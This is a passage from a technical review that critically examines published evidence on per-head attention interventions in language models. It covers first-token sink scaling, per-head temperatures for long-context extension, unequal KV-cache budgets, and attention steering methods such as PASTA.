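Only the gains on BoolQ and SUBJ exceed twice the rough standard error. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because both versions of the model presumably answered the same questions and got many of the same ones right. If exactly one version was right on 10% of 500 questions, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the gains on SST-5 and TREC would also exceed twice that. The accuracies alone don't show how often that happened.

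The pattern across datasets is stronger evidence than most of the single results. Scaling only the selected heads beat scaling all heads on 13 datasets and tied on one. If selection made no difference, the chance of winning all 13, leaving out the tie, would be one in 8,192. But the pattern is evidence for selection only if the test questions are separate from the calibration questions. Even then, it doesn't show that the sorting found the right heads, because Han and colleagues didn't test random subsets of heads, which might also beat scaling all of them.

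SUBJ provides the best evidence for scaling only selected heads. Scaling all heads barely changed accuracy, which was 44.8% at γ = 2, 44.6% at γ = 0.6 and 45.2% at the tuned strength. Scaling a subset of heads raised it to 66.6%. Perhaps scaling some heads improves the answers and scaling others worsens them, so the effects cancel when all heads are scaled. Or the model may have been biased towards one of the two labels, and scaling the subset may have shifted that bias.

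The BoolQ result is less convincing because the uniform setting seems to have been poorly tuned. Uniform scaling scored 71.2%, but a fixed γ of 0.6 in all heads scored 72.0%. A search that included 0.6 should have found it, unless another value did better on the calibration questions. The accuracy axes of two other BoolQ plots extend to 78% and 80%, and both plots include scaling in all heads. If uniform scaling can reach 78%, the advantage of selection on BoolQ falls from 11.2 points to 4.4, and the average advantage in classification falls from 6.9 to 5.9.

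### What the other comparisons add

Han and colleagues used a single random seed, 42, and report no error bars. There seems to be no independent replication. Small differences in set-up also seem to affect the results a lot. The untouched model scored 73.2% on SST-2 in the main comparison but 64.4% with what they call the full prompt in a test of different prompts. That 8.8-point gap is more than four times the advantage of selected heads on this dataset.

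ZeroTuning also improved other models:

| Model | Classification, untouched | Classification, ZeroTuning | Multiple choice, untouched | Multiple choice, ZeroTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.10 | 68.19 | 63.10 | 64.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 67.67 | 71.87 | 60.05 | 62.20 |

The fifteenth dataset, MT-Bench, consists of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 7.80 to 7.97 and Llama-2-13B from 6.65 to 6.92, almost entirely in the second turn. These results suggest that scaling attention to the first token helps more than one model. They don't show whether scaling selected heads is better than scaling all heads, because Han and colleagues don't report results for scaling all heads in these tests.

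The same problem affects the comparison with earlier methods. One of these is ACT, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, introduced. It looks for further attention sinks among the later tokens and reduces their attention. The other, Auto-PASTA, asks the model to pick out the important words in a question and then increases attention to them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were:

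| Method | Classification | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 59.73 | 58.84 |
| ACT | 60.11 | 59.15 |
| Auto-PASTA | 63.73 | 60.18 |
| First token, all heads | 64.59 | 60.49 |
| First token, selected heads | 71.44 | 61.48 |

Uniformly scaling attention to the first token beats both earlier methods, ACT and Auto-PASTA, on average, though it beats Auto-PASTA only slightly. ACT's average is low partly because it scored 58.6% on BoolQ, 11 points below the unmodified model. Han and colleagues ran ACT only on this model because ACT needs direct access to the attention weights.

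### Answers in the wrong format

Qwen-2-7B scored 13% on SUBJ, where guessing should give about 50% because there are only two labels, so it probably gave many answers that weren't valid labels. ZeroTuning raised its score to 54.4%, which is only slightly better than guessing, yet this dataset accounts for 45% of Qwen's average gain in classification.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that part of ZeroTuning's improvement comes from fewer format errors. On SST-2, the model sometimes answers "neutral" although the prompt allows only "positive" and "negative", and ZeroTuning makes this less common. For example, the unmodified model answered "neutral" for a review that mentions both a "tragic loss" and the film's power, and with γ = 2 the answer changed to "positive". In a BoolQ example about rain from a cloudless sky, the correct answer is "True". Han and colleagues present the output with γ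 = 0.3 as an improvement, although it starts with "True" and then also gives "False".

Fixing the format is useful, but a worked example in the prompt can do that too. When Han and colleagues added examples, most of ZeroTuning's advantage on BoolQ disappeared:

| Examples in the prompt | BoolQ, untouched | BoolQ, ZeroTuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 82.4 | 12.8 |
| One | 80.4 | 82.4 | 2.0 |
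| Two | 83.4 | 85.0 | 1.6 |

The untouched model with two examples did better than ZeroTuning with none. But examples didn't help on every dataset, and on MMLU, one example lowered the untouched model's accuracy from 67.4% to 61.8%. On the mathematics questions of AQUA, ZeroTuning's advantage over the untouched model was largest with two examples, at 7.1 points.

Han and colleagues also compared ZeroTuning with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices, using the same 500 labelled BoolQ questions for both. LoRA reached 81.2% accuracy, ZeroTuning 82.4% and the two together 83.6%. LoRA and ZeroTuning differ by six questions out of 500, too few to rank them. Han and colleagues describe their LoRA set-up as small and expect that stronger fine-tuning might learn a similar adjustment to first-token attention by itself.

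Adding one example to the prompt, fine-tuning a little and changing selected heads each bring BoolQ accuracy to between 80% and 83%. The simplest explanation is that the unmodified model made some error in handling the task that is easy to correct in several ways. This makes it less likely that the selected heads caused the problem.

ZeroTuning mostly corrects answers that the model gave with low confidence. According to Han and colleagues, it can't override high-confidence mistakes that come from the model's training. In one SST-2 example, the unmodified model gave the wrong label with high confidence, and changing γ only increased that confidence. High-confidence format errors can be easier to correct. In another example, the model answered "neutral" with equal confidence, but raising γ produced the right label.

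Irrelevant text at the start of the prompt also seems to cause format errors. With 300 extra tokens between the first token and the question, the unmodified model's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 73.2% to 32.0%, far below chance. ZeroTuning still reached 85.4% with the heads and γ chosen for the original prompts. These settings also worked on the longer prompts, but we can't tell whether selecting heads mattered without a result for scaling all heads uniformly on the same prompts.

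### Choosing heads without known answers

An earlier version of Han and colleagues' paper listed the need for correct answers as a limitation. The published version adds a variant that works without them, choosing the heads and γ that minimise the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Unlike attention entropy, this entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its output.

The variant relies on a pattern in the uniform experiments, where the γ that gave the lowest output entropy also gave the highest accuracy. On five datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, Han and colleagues found the variant highly competitive with the version that uses correct answers. Because the variant doesn't need those answers, an engineer could run it on users' questions.

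Output entropy is unreliable for single questions. When γ falls below 1, the model can become very confident in an invalid answer on questions where it was uncertain, while it becomes less confident on questions where it was certain. Han and colleagues found that these opposite changes cancel out on average. When γ rises above 1, accuracy improves on both kinds of question, which gives the search a clear direction. This explanation depends on the mix of questions, so the variant could go wrong on a task where the model is confidently wrong about most of them.

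### Which heads would be over-mixing?

Han and colleagues describe the selected heads as "over-mixing or under-mixing" but don't specify which class is which. If mixing means transfer, the up-effective heads would be the over-mixing ones, because answers improve when these heads write less.

Their explanation of the results suggests the opposite label. They argue that raising γ helps because it spreads attention more evenly over a film review. If so, an up-effective head draws on too few tokens and is under-mixing in breadth. Sink scaling can't correct that within the head itself, but the head could still be labelled either over-mixing or under-mixing, depending on whether "mixing" means transfer or breadth.

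The down-effective class may also include heads that already transfer the right amount. Accuracy falls whether γ is raised or lowered in such a head, but the test at γ = 1.5 detects only the fall from raising it, so the head is classed as down-effective and appears to be under-mixing. If this class is the larger one, as on MMLU, ZeroTuning may then reduce attention to the sink in heads where that attention was useful.

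Han and colleagues suggest that some heads support broad reasoning over the whole text and others focus on important tokens, and they leave this for future work. They do not sort the heads by how broadly they attend, although measuring this on the same calibration questions would take little compute. If up-effective heads were no broader or narrower than the rest, breadth could not explain why they respond to γ. If they differed clearly, an engineer could find candidates for correction without testing each head.

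## One setting for all heads or one for each head in long contexts

A head's attention weights sum to one however long the text is, so each token gets less weight on average in a longer text. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 and all the others score 0. The relevant token gets 60% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, 13% in a text of 1,000 and 1.5% in a text of 10,000. Researchers call this effect attention dilution or attention fading. A head that picks out one word in short texts can spread its attention too broadly in long ones because of it.

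The usual remedy is to sharpen every head as the text grows. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, multiplied every attention score by the logarithm of the text length $n$. A token with score $s$, among others with score 0, then has the weight

$$\frac{n^{s}}{n^{s} + n - 1}$$

If $s$ is 1, the token keeps just over half the weight at any length. As the length grows, its share approaches 100% if $s$ is above 1 and falls towards zero if $s$ is below 1, so the same rule keeps the token's weight from vanishing in some heads but not others. Chiang and Cholak proved that a transformer with this scaling can recognise whether a string begins with a 1, with an error as small as desired. In their translation experiments, the scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when the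 model was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) also scales scores with the logarithm of the length. As *TabICLv2* (2026) points out, each head learns its own multiplier, so this version already allows a different setting for each head.

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, use one attention temperature $t$ for all heads. If the new text length is $s$ times the length the model was trained on, YaRN multiplies every score by

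$$\frac{1}{t} = (1 + 0.1 \ln s)^2$$

Peng and colleagues found this rule by extending four LLaMA models by various factors and finding the temperature that gave the lowest perplexity. For a model extended from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, the rule multiplies the attention scores by 1.46. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* classifies YaRN's multiplier as growing with the square of the logarithm of the length. This is correct in the limit, but the squared term overtakes the linear one only when the text is about 485 million times the trained length.

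YaRN also changes how the model represents position. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. Some pairs rotate fast and others slowly. In a text much longer than any in training, the slow pairs reach angles that are new to the model. For Llama models, YaRN slows a pair by the full factor $s$ if it makes less than one turn within the trained length. It does not change pairs that make more than 32 turns, and it partly slows those in between.

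Dilution may not affect all layers equally. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) measured attention entropy as the text got longer and found a steady rise only in the first two layers. Sharpening attention in every layer with one temperature would therefore also sharpen heads whose attention had not spread.

### Why two heads can need opposite corrections

Wang and colleagues base AdaRoPE on a distinction between two kinds of head. As the text grows, the effective number of tokens should stay constant for retrieval heads, which locate a particular item, and increase for aggregating heads, which summarise the whole text.

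Suppose a retrieval head gives a share $\eta$ of its attention to newly added text. Its output is then $1-\eta$ parts the old output and $\eta$ parts the average value of the new tokens, so a small $\eta$ means a small change. With $\beta = 2$, the effective number follows

$$\frac{1}{\mathcal{E}_{\text{after}}} = \frac{(1-\eta)^2}{\mathcal{E}_{\text{before}}} + \frac{\eta^2}{\mathcal{E}_{\text{added}}}$$

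where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{added}}$ covers the new tokens alone. If the new tokens share their attention widely, the last term is negligible. A head that starts with an effective number of 2 then ends at 2.04 if it loses 1% of its attention to the new text, and at about 8 if it loses half. An almost constant effective number therefore implies an almost unchanged output.

The theorem as printed omits a condition that this argument needs. If the new text contains a strong distractor and the head moves nearly all its attention from the right word to the distractor, the effective number is about 1 before and after, but the output is completely different. With $\beta = 2$, the conclusion holds if attention is spread more widely among the added tokens alone than among the original ones, which Wang and colleagues consider typical of retrieval. A constant effective number can rule out dilution but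 can't show that the head has found the right word.

For a head that should average $n$ tokens evenly, the relation is exact:

$$\mathcal{E} = n\,e^{-D}$$

Here $D$ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far the actual weights are from equal ones. Keeping $D$ at or below 0.1 requires an effective number of at least 90% of the text length. A head that should favour some parts of the text, such as the end, has a similar lower limit if those parts grow with the text. No token's proper share then exceeds a constant divided by $n$, so the head must spread its attention over a number of tokens proportional to $n$.

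The next table applies YaRN's multiplier of 1.46 to two invented heads. The retrieval head gives its target a score of 10 and every other token 0. The aggregating head's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For such scores, the analysis by Wang and colleagues gives an effective number of about $n e^{-\lambda^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier.

| Measure | 8,192 tokens | 65,536 tokens, scores unchanged | 65,536 tokens, scores times 1.46 |
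|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval head: weight on the target | 73% | 25% | 97% |
| Retrieval head: effective number | 1.9 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| Aggregating head: effective number | 3,010 | 24,100 | 7,800 |

YaRN's multiplier more than restores the retrieval head's weight on the target, but it cuts the aggregating head's coverage from 37% of the text to 12%. The retrieval head needs a multiplier of 1.21 to keep 73% of its weight on the target, while the aggregating head needs 1.

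The two heads that Wang and colleagues measured in LLaMA-3-8B fit these patterns. Head 13 in layer 0 broadened as the text grew, while head 17 in layer 29 stayed narrow. But the measurements don't show what either head does, and head 17 isn't an example of dilution because it stayed narrow without correction.

### A learned temperature for each head

AdaRoPE multiplies the scores of head $h$ by

$$\lambda_h = \frac{(\ln(1 + r))^{\gamma_h}}{\tau_h}$$

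Here $r$ is the length of the text divided by a fixed reference length, or 1 if the text is shorter. For each head, training sets a temperature $\tau_h$, which applies at all lengths, and a number $\gamma_h$, which determines how much the head sharpens once the text exceeds the reference length. If $\gamma_h$ is zero, length has no effect. With a reference length of 8,192 and $\gamma_h = 0.1$, the multiplier grows by 12% between 8,192 and 65,536 tokens.

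Solving $\mathcal{E} = n e^{-\lambda^2}$ for the multiplier gives $\lambda = \sqrt{\ln(n/\mathcal{E})}$, which is where the power of a logarithm comes from. If a head's effective number should grow in proportion to the length of the text, the multiplier stays constant. If it should grow somewhat more slowly, the multiplier must rise with the square root of the log length. For a head to stay on a single token, the multiplier must rise even faster.

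AdaRoPE also learns separate rotation frequencies for each head. YaRN applies the same slowing to every head. This can disturb a head that attends to the previous token, because that head relies on exact angles, and it may attend to earlier tokens instead. But a head that gathers information from distant tokens needs the slowing to extend its range.

Wang and colleagues first trained four models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The table gives their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The alternatives are partial RoPE, which leaves some pairs unrotated; ALiBi, which lowers the scores of distant tokens at a fixed rate for each head; and a version with no position encoding.

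| Model | Ordinary RoPE | Best alternative | AdaRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 430M parameters | 50.65 | 51.17 | 51.23 |
| Qwen3 with gated attention, 430M | 50.42 | 51.24 | 51.36 |
| LLaMA, 1.3B | 56.71 | 56.82 | 57.94 |
| OLMoE, 2.7B | 55.76 | 55.49 | 56.66 |

AdaRoPE scores 0.91 points higher than ordinary RoPE on average, but only about 0.1 points higher than the best alternative in the two smallest models.

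Accuracy shows little about how much the learned temperatures contribute. Removing them from the smaller LLaMA model lowered its average from 51.23 to 50.77, but most of this fall came from BoolQ, and the score on another benchmark rose by 1.7 points. The training loss is a finer measure. It was 2.692 with ordinary RoPE and 2.663 with AdaRoPE. Removing the learned temperatures from AdaRoPE raised the loss to 2.683, and making all heads share one learned set of frequencies raised it to 2.685, so either change lost more than two thirds of the improvement. Replacing the learned temperatures with a fixed logarithmic rule gave 2.687.

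The learned values of $\gamma_h$ were highest in the first layer and settled at around 0.1 in later ones, which agrees with the finding that entropy rises with length mainly in the earliest layers. Individual heads varied widely. One head in layer 7 learned a $\gamma_h$ of 0.371, which nearly doubles its scores between 64 and 4,096 tokens, and its effective number stayed small. A head in layer 3 learned 0.019, which raises its scores by 3%, and its effective number grew with text length. Wang and colleagues found that heads with a larger $\gamma_h$ generally had a smaller effective number. A larger $\gamma_h$ itself sharpens the head, which accounts for part of this relationship, so the relationship doesn't show that those heads needed sharpening.

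### Extending finished models

For the comparison with YaRN, Wang and colleagues extended LLaMA-3-8B's context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. They froze the model's weights and trained only AdaRoPE's temperatures and frequencies on 100 samples from a collection of books, starting from YaRN-style settings. They then tested the model on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks that mostly involve finding planted facts. In another experiment, they also trained small additional matrices with LoRA on 600 million tokens.

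| LLaMA-3-8B | Short tasks | RULER 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.79 | 82.37 | – | – | – |
| YaRN | 62.53 | 75.76 | 71.10 | 66.84 | 12.80 |
| AdaRoPE | 63.05 | 82.07 | 77.86 | 70.55 | 51.87 |
| YaRN, then LoRA | 63.99 | 83.34 | 80.23 | 73.84 | 61.60 |
| AdaRoPE, then AdaRoPE and LoRA together | 63.55 | 84.03 | 82.91 | 76.03 | 69.09 |

The 39-point lead at 64K is impressive for so little training, but separate settings for each head aren't the only difference between the methods. AdaRoPE also learned its settings from long books, while YaRN's came from a formula. With LoRA training for both, the lead shrank to 7.5 points. When AdaRoPE and LoRA were trained together from the start, without the initial stage on 100 samples, the score at 64K was 61.62, almost exactly the same as YaRN with LoRA.

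These results also combine the effects of temperatures and frequencies. Ablations on a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, separate the two. The table below shows RULER scores averaged over the four lengths.

| Temperatures | Frequencies | 100 samples, weights frozen | With LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN's | YaRN's | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| Learned per head | YaRN's | 19.2 | 31.6 |
| YaRN's | Learned per head | 15.7 | 33.3 |
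| Learned per head | Learned, shared by all heads | 17.5 | 33.0 |
| Learned per head | Learned per head | 22.6 | 37.6 |

Per-head temperatures help more when the frequencies are also learned per head. They then add 6.8 and 4.3 points in the two experiments, compared with about 2 points in each with YaRN's frequencies. Learning per-head frequencies without the temperatures made the frozen model worse than YaRN.

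The last two rows compare learned frequencies that all heads share with learned frequencies for each head. Separate frequencies are better by 5.0 and 4.6 points, which is good evidence for per-head settings because both versions learn from the data. There is no such comparison for temperature. Wang and colleagues compared per-head temperatures with fixed rules or none, but never with one learned schedule for all heads, so the benefit could come partly from learning rather than from separate values.

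The learned values suggest that a shared schedule might do fairly well. In an even smaller SmolLM2 model, most values of $\tau_h$ were close to 1 and most of $\gamma_h$ were positive, so most heads had learned to sharpen somewhat in long texts, though a few sharpened much more.

Wang and colleagues also reset the heads in this model, one at a time, to their settings before training. Most resets barely changed the loss on long texts, but a few mattered noticeably more. The head that found planted facts most reliably in a separate test was among the most influential, and it was the most sensitive to losing its learned frequencies. This is unusually good evidence about a head's function because it doesn't depend on how broadly the head attends. But it points to a fault in how the head represented position, not necessarily in how broadly it attended.

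Even the largest single effect was small compared with AdaRoPE's total advantage over YaRN, so the gain must come from many heads together. A direct test of selective intervention would keep the learned settings in the most influential heads and reset all the others at once.

Measurements of breadth before and after the extension only partly show what AdaRoPE changed. Narrow heads stayed about as narrow, and heads that were already broad became broader. The comparison with YaRN is unclear because the text and the figure caption are inconsistent about whether YaRN disturbs the narrow heads with its temperature or without it.

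### Dividing a fixed amount of memory

Fixing the total memory allows a stricter comparison of uniform and per-head settings. A model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. To save memory, an engineer can remove some tokens from a head's cache, but that head can then no longer attend to them. The engineer can let every head store the same number of tokens or divide the same total unequally among the heads.

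*Ada-KV* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) keeps more tokens for heads with dispersed attention. Within each layer, it pools the attention weights of all heads, selects the largest, and keeps as many tokens for each head as that head has weights in the selection. For example, suppose one head has weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 and another has 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Keeping the top two tokens for each head preserves 1.50 of the total weight of 2. Keeping the four largest weights overall, one from the first head and three from the second, preserves 1.70.

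Feng and colleagues prove that this choice minimises an upper bound on how much the layer's output can change:

$$\text{change} \le 2C\,(h - \text{total weight kept})$$

Here $h$ is the number of heads and $C$ is a limit on the size of their transformed value vectors. Because $C$ is the same for every head, the bound doesn't distinguish a sink with an empty value from a token that supplies content. A head with 90% of its weight on a sink would count as sharp, even if the rest is spread over many words. Ada-KV limits the risk of a bad division by allocating only a fifth of the memory according to the attention weights by default and sharing the rest equally among the heads.

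The gain depends heavily on the task. Feng and colleagues added Ada-KV to SnapKV, a method that selects tokens by recent attention, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on RULER with 16,000-token texts. The model had to compress each text before it received the question. With 20% of the cache, the score rose from 44.02 to 53.29, and with 80% it rose from 87.59 to 92.67. On LongBench, a collection of more realistic tasks, the score rose only from 47.84 to 48.16 when the model knew the question in advance and kept an average of 1,024 tokens per head. The full cache scored 49.20, so the unequal division recovered about a quarter of the loss under SnapKV alone.

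Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, make a sharper distinction. Retrieval heads keep the whole text, while "streaming" heads keep only the sink tokens at the start and the most recent tokens. To sort the heads, they give each one a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and blend its two possible outputs:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{streaming attention}$$

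The model reads long texts that contain ten hidden passkeys and has to repeat them. Training adjusts only the $\alpha$ values, keeping the model's final vectors on the passkeys close to the originals while a penalty pushes $\alpha$ down. Heads that still have a high $\alpha$ at the end are labeled retrieval heads. In models where several heads share keys and values, the whole group gets one label.

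Cutting the middle of the text out of the retrieval heads' memory severely damaged passkey recall, but doing the same to streaming heads had little effect. On a test of finding one planted fact, accuracy stayed comparable to full attention when 25% of the heads were retrieval heads in a model whose heads had separate keys and values, and when 50% were in a model whose heads shared them. Xiao, Tang and colleagues also report a better balance of memory and accuracy on LongBench than earlier compression methods. But those methods choose tokens differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of treating heads unequally. *ZigzagAttention* (2025) builds on this approach but makes all the heads in a layer the same type, either retrieval or streaming.

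*Mixture of Attention Spans* (2024) limits each head to a window of recent tokens. Window lengths differ between heads, and each head has its own rule for how its window grows with the text. Part of the evidence for this design is that retrieval accuracy varied by 65% depending on which layers used the same window. With inputs of about 4,000 tokens, a 2,000-token window did less harm in layers 9 to 11 than in layers 17 to 19. These findings show that a uniform window affects some layers more than others, but they do not measure the gain from mixing window lengths at the same average length.

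### Does it matter which head gets the memory?

Dividing memory unequally among heads could help simply because a few heads get a lot of it, whichever heads they are. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* by shuffling the heads' budgets. They trained a small network to rank the stored tokens of Qwen3-0.6B and kept an average of 2,048 of 8,192 tokens. Their main method gives each head just enough tokens to retain a set share of its attention, and that share is the same for all heads.

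| Division of the same total memory | RULER score |
|---|---|
| Equal for all heads | 58.86 |
| Unequal, with the budgets shuffled among heads | 57.14 |
| Unequal, fixed in advance for each head | 62.33 |
| Unequal, matched to each head on each text | 67.60 |
| Full cache, for comparison | 70.01 |

Shuffling the budgets among heads made the result slightly worse than dividing the budget equally. Two runs of the main method with different random seeds differed by only 0.28 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 10-point gap between matched and shuffled budgets. Because the shuffled version uses exactly the same set of budgets, this gap is stronger evidence for treating heads individually than an improvement over a uniform setting alone.

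The fixed budgets achieved only 40% of the total gain. *Mixture of Attention Spans* reports that heads' attention spans stay mostly constant across tasks, but the amount of memory a head needs evidently still varies from text to text, and a permanent label for each head would not capture that.

Other recent work supports unequal budgets, especially when memory is scarce. *ARC-KV* (2026) replaced its fixed per-head budgets with equal ones in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, fell by 1.68 to 16.22 points, and by more than 10 whenever the cache held less than 10% of the text. In *KVSculpt* (2026), adding per-head budgets to per-layer ones brought the compressed model's predictions closer to the original's by 1% to 58%, depending on the text.

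Newer methods differ in how they find the heads that need more memory. *ChampionKV* (2026) uses a single number for how concentrated each head's attention is, a direct application of measured breadth. *PeekKV* (2026) gives 44% of the memory to the top 10% of head groups in Llama-3.1-8B, while more than half of the groups get less than half an equal share. The gaps between methods narrow as total memory grows, since a large budget leaves little to redistribute. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) still divides each layer's memory equally by default and tests unequal budgets only as a variation.

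These experiments show that heads differ in how many tokens they need to keep doing what they already do, but not whether a head was already attending too broadly or too narrowly. Ada-KV relies on the existing attention weights, and both DuoAttention and the method of Gu, Yang and colleagues train their selection to reproduce the original model's results. If a head spreads its attention over too many tokens, all three methods will tend to preserve that fault.

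An improvement over the full cache would be better evidence of over-mixing. Gu, Yang and colleagues report one in a test of mathematical reasoning. Using a method called Random Attention, limited to 1,024 stored tokens per head, Qwen3-8B solved 86.9% of the Math500 problems, compared with 83.2% with the full cache. But its answers were also 40% longer, which may have helped. On the harder AIME25 problems, with 2,048 stored tokens, it solved only 38.8%, compared with 70.0% with the full cache.

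## Sharpening, redirecting or silencing chosen heads in a finished model

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, made a vision-language model slightly better at counting by sharpening a small set of heads. They found these heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 784, by activation patching between 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of black dots. They scored each head's importance by how far patching it shifted the answer, and 43 heads passed their threshold of 0.05. Some of these carry information from the image to the text, and others assemble the answer in late layers. Che and colleagues then multiplied the attention scores of heads in both groups by

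$$\beta_h = \alpha\,\gamma_h$$

where $\alpha$ is 1.2 and $\gamma_h$ is the head's importance score. A multiplier above 1 lowers the attention temperature and sharpens the head.

The formula can't exactly match the experiment. The highest importance score, 0.80, gives a multiplier of 0.96, and a score near the threshold gives 0.06. Both are below 1, so they would broaden attention. The appendix also says $\alpha = 1$ leaves attention unmodified, which is true only if every $\gamma_h$ is 1. Either the scores were rescaled first or every chosen head got the same multiplier of 1.2. In the second case, the intervention would apply the same mild sharpening to every chosen head, turning a 3:1 ratio between two weights into 3.7:1.

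They applied it to a model that they had already fine-tuned on synthetic counting images:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SynReal (counting) | PixMo-Count | MMMU | RealWorldQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.48 | 58.79 | 54.89 | 61.96 | 57.30 |
| Fine-tuned | 79.78 | 61.67 | 56.00 | 63.14 | 58.10 |
| Fine-tuned with an added attention loss | 82.34 | 63.32 | 56.11 | 64.05 | 58.20 |
| The same, with chosen heads altered | 84.83 | 64.15 | 56.33 | 64.14 | 58.30 |

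Altering the heads added 2.5 points on SynReal, but that test has only about 180 images, so the gain is four or five images. It added 0.8 points on PixMo-Count and 0.1 to 0.2 on the three general benchmarks.

Sharpening may not account for all of even these gains. In the appendix, sharpening alone scored 56.33, 64.12 and 58.20 on the general benchmarks. The scores in the last row of the table exactly match those of a different version, which also scales up the chosen heads' outputs. Scaling the outputs affects transfer, not breadth. The appendix also shows that the average over the general benchmarks barely changes with $\alpha$, from 59.45 without sharpening to 59.39, 59.55 and 59.46 at $\alpha$ = 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.

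Neither the main tables nor the appendix includes a version that sharpens every head or a random set of heads, so the experiment can't show that choosing the heads mattered. It also doesn't correct over-mixing, because sharpening the chosen heads strengthens a pattern they already had. Che and colleagues chose them for their influence on the answer and describe their attention as already highly targeted. Head 17 in layer 19, for example, put 48% of its image attention on regions with objects, although dots occupy only about 4% of the grid cells in an average image.

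### Steering attention towards marked text

An older method, PASTA, does have an all-heads comparison. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, wanted users to be able to emphasise part of a prompt, such as an instruction to answer in the data format JSON. In the chosen heads, PASTA multiplies the weight on every unmarked token by 0.01 and rescales the row to sum to one. If the marked text had a share $m$ of the attention, its new share is

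$$m' = \frac{m}{m + 0.01\,(1-m)}$$

A share of 10% becomes 92%, and a share of 1% becomes 50%.

To choose heads, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. They ranked the heads by how well the model then performed and kept those near the top of every task's ranking. In LLaMA-7B, the tasks' top 300 heads had 25 in common, their top 400 had 53, and their top 500 had 86. If those counts cover all four tasks, unrelated rankings of the model's 1,024 heads would have shared about 8, 24 and 58. The rankings therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

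Steering the chosen heads raised LLaMA-7B's average score from 67.3 to 95.5. On the JSON task, steering all heads did worse than not steering at all. Zhang and colleagues think this amplified the instruction but weakened everything else the model needed. Attention sinks may be a more specific reason. Suppose a nearly idle head has 90% of its weight on the first token, 9% on other text and 1% on the instruction. PASTA would give the instruction half of this head's attention, so the head would start writing a lot into the residual stream. Steering every head would do this to many idle heads at once.

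The choice of heads also affected the kind of improvement. The table compares three ways of combining the rankings. The last two columns cover the JSON task, where the model had to give a person's occupation.

| Heads steered | LLaMA-7B average | GPT-J average | GPT-J, valid JSON | GPT-J, right answer in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.29 | 44.96 | 28.83 | 25.09 |
| Best for the task being tested | 96.57 | 93.29 | 85.71 | 79.39 |
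| Among the best for any task | 92.22 | 88.21 | 72.61 | 64.89 |
| Among the best for every task | 95.46 | 85.22 | 91.50 | 18.63 |

With the heads selected for every task, GPT-J produced valid JSON far more often but gave the right occupation less often than before. An engineer who measured only the format would have picked this set, which was the worst of the three.

The all-heads result is weaker evidence for selecting heads than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the factor at 0.01 after finding that the chosen heads weren't sensitive to it. Steering all heads at once might have needed a gentler change. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) supports this. Its method adds a constant to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every layer and head. PASTA's operation is the same, since multiplying the weights of unmarked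 tokens by 0.01 is equivalent to adding 4.6 to the scores of marked tokens. Across 15 tasks, the uniform method matched or beat the earlier steering methods it was compared with. Too large a constant suppresses context the model needs, according to the paper, which could explain why PASTA failed when applied to all heads.

PASTA's steering strength doesn't always suit the chosen heads either. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steered 50 heads, and the recommended factor of 0.01 lowered performance on IFEval, a test of instruction following. However, this version of PASTA ranked the heads on only 10 examples. If each example is scored as right or wrong, a head can get only 11 scores, so hundreds of heads must tie.

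Ranking heads on so few examples saves computation, as does searching by layer. Auto-PASTA, introduced in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024), first steers whole layers and then tests single heads only in the best ones. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, testing every layer and then each head in the best six takes 224 tests instead of 1,024. This shortcut assumes that the best heads to steer are in the layers that do best when steered whole.

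### Moving attention from sinks to the image

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, chose heads by where their attention goes. In models that handle images and text, some background patches of an image, which they call visual sinks, receive a lot of attention whatever word the model is processing. Hiding these patches from the text barely changed the model's performance, while hiding the same number of random patches lowered it considerably.

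Their method first rejects any head that gives the image less than 20% of its attention. Of the remaining heads, it keeps those that give at least 50%, 80% or 90% (depending on the type of task) of their image attention to patches other than sinks. Because the method recalculates this share for every text token, it can change a head at one position but not at the next, which suits heads that are idle on some inputs and active on others.

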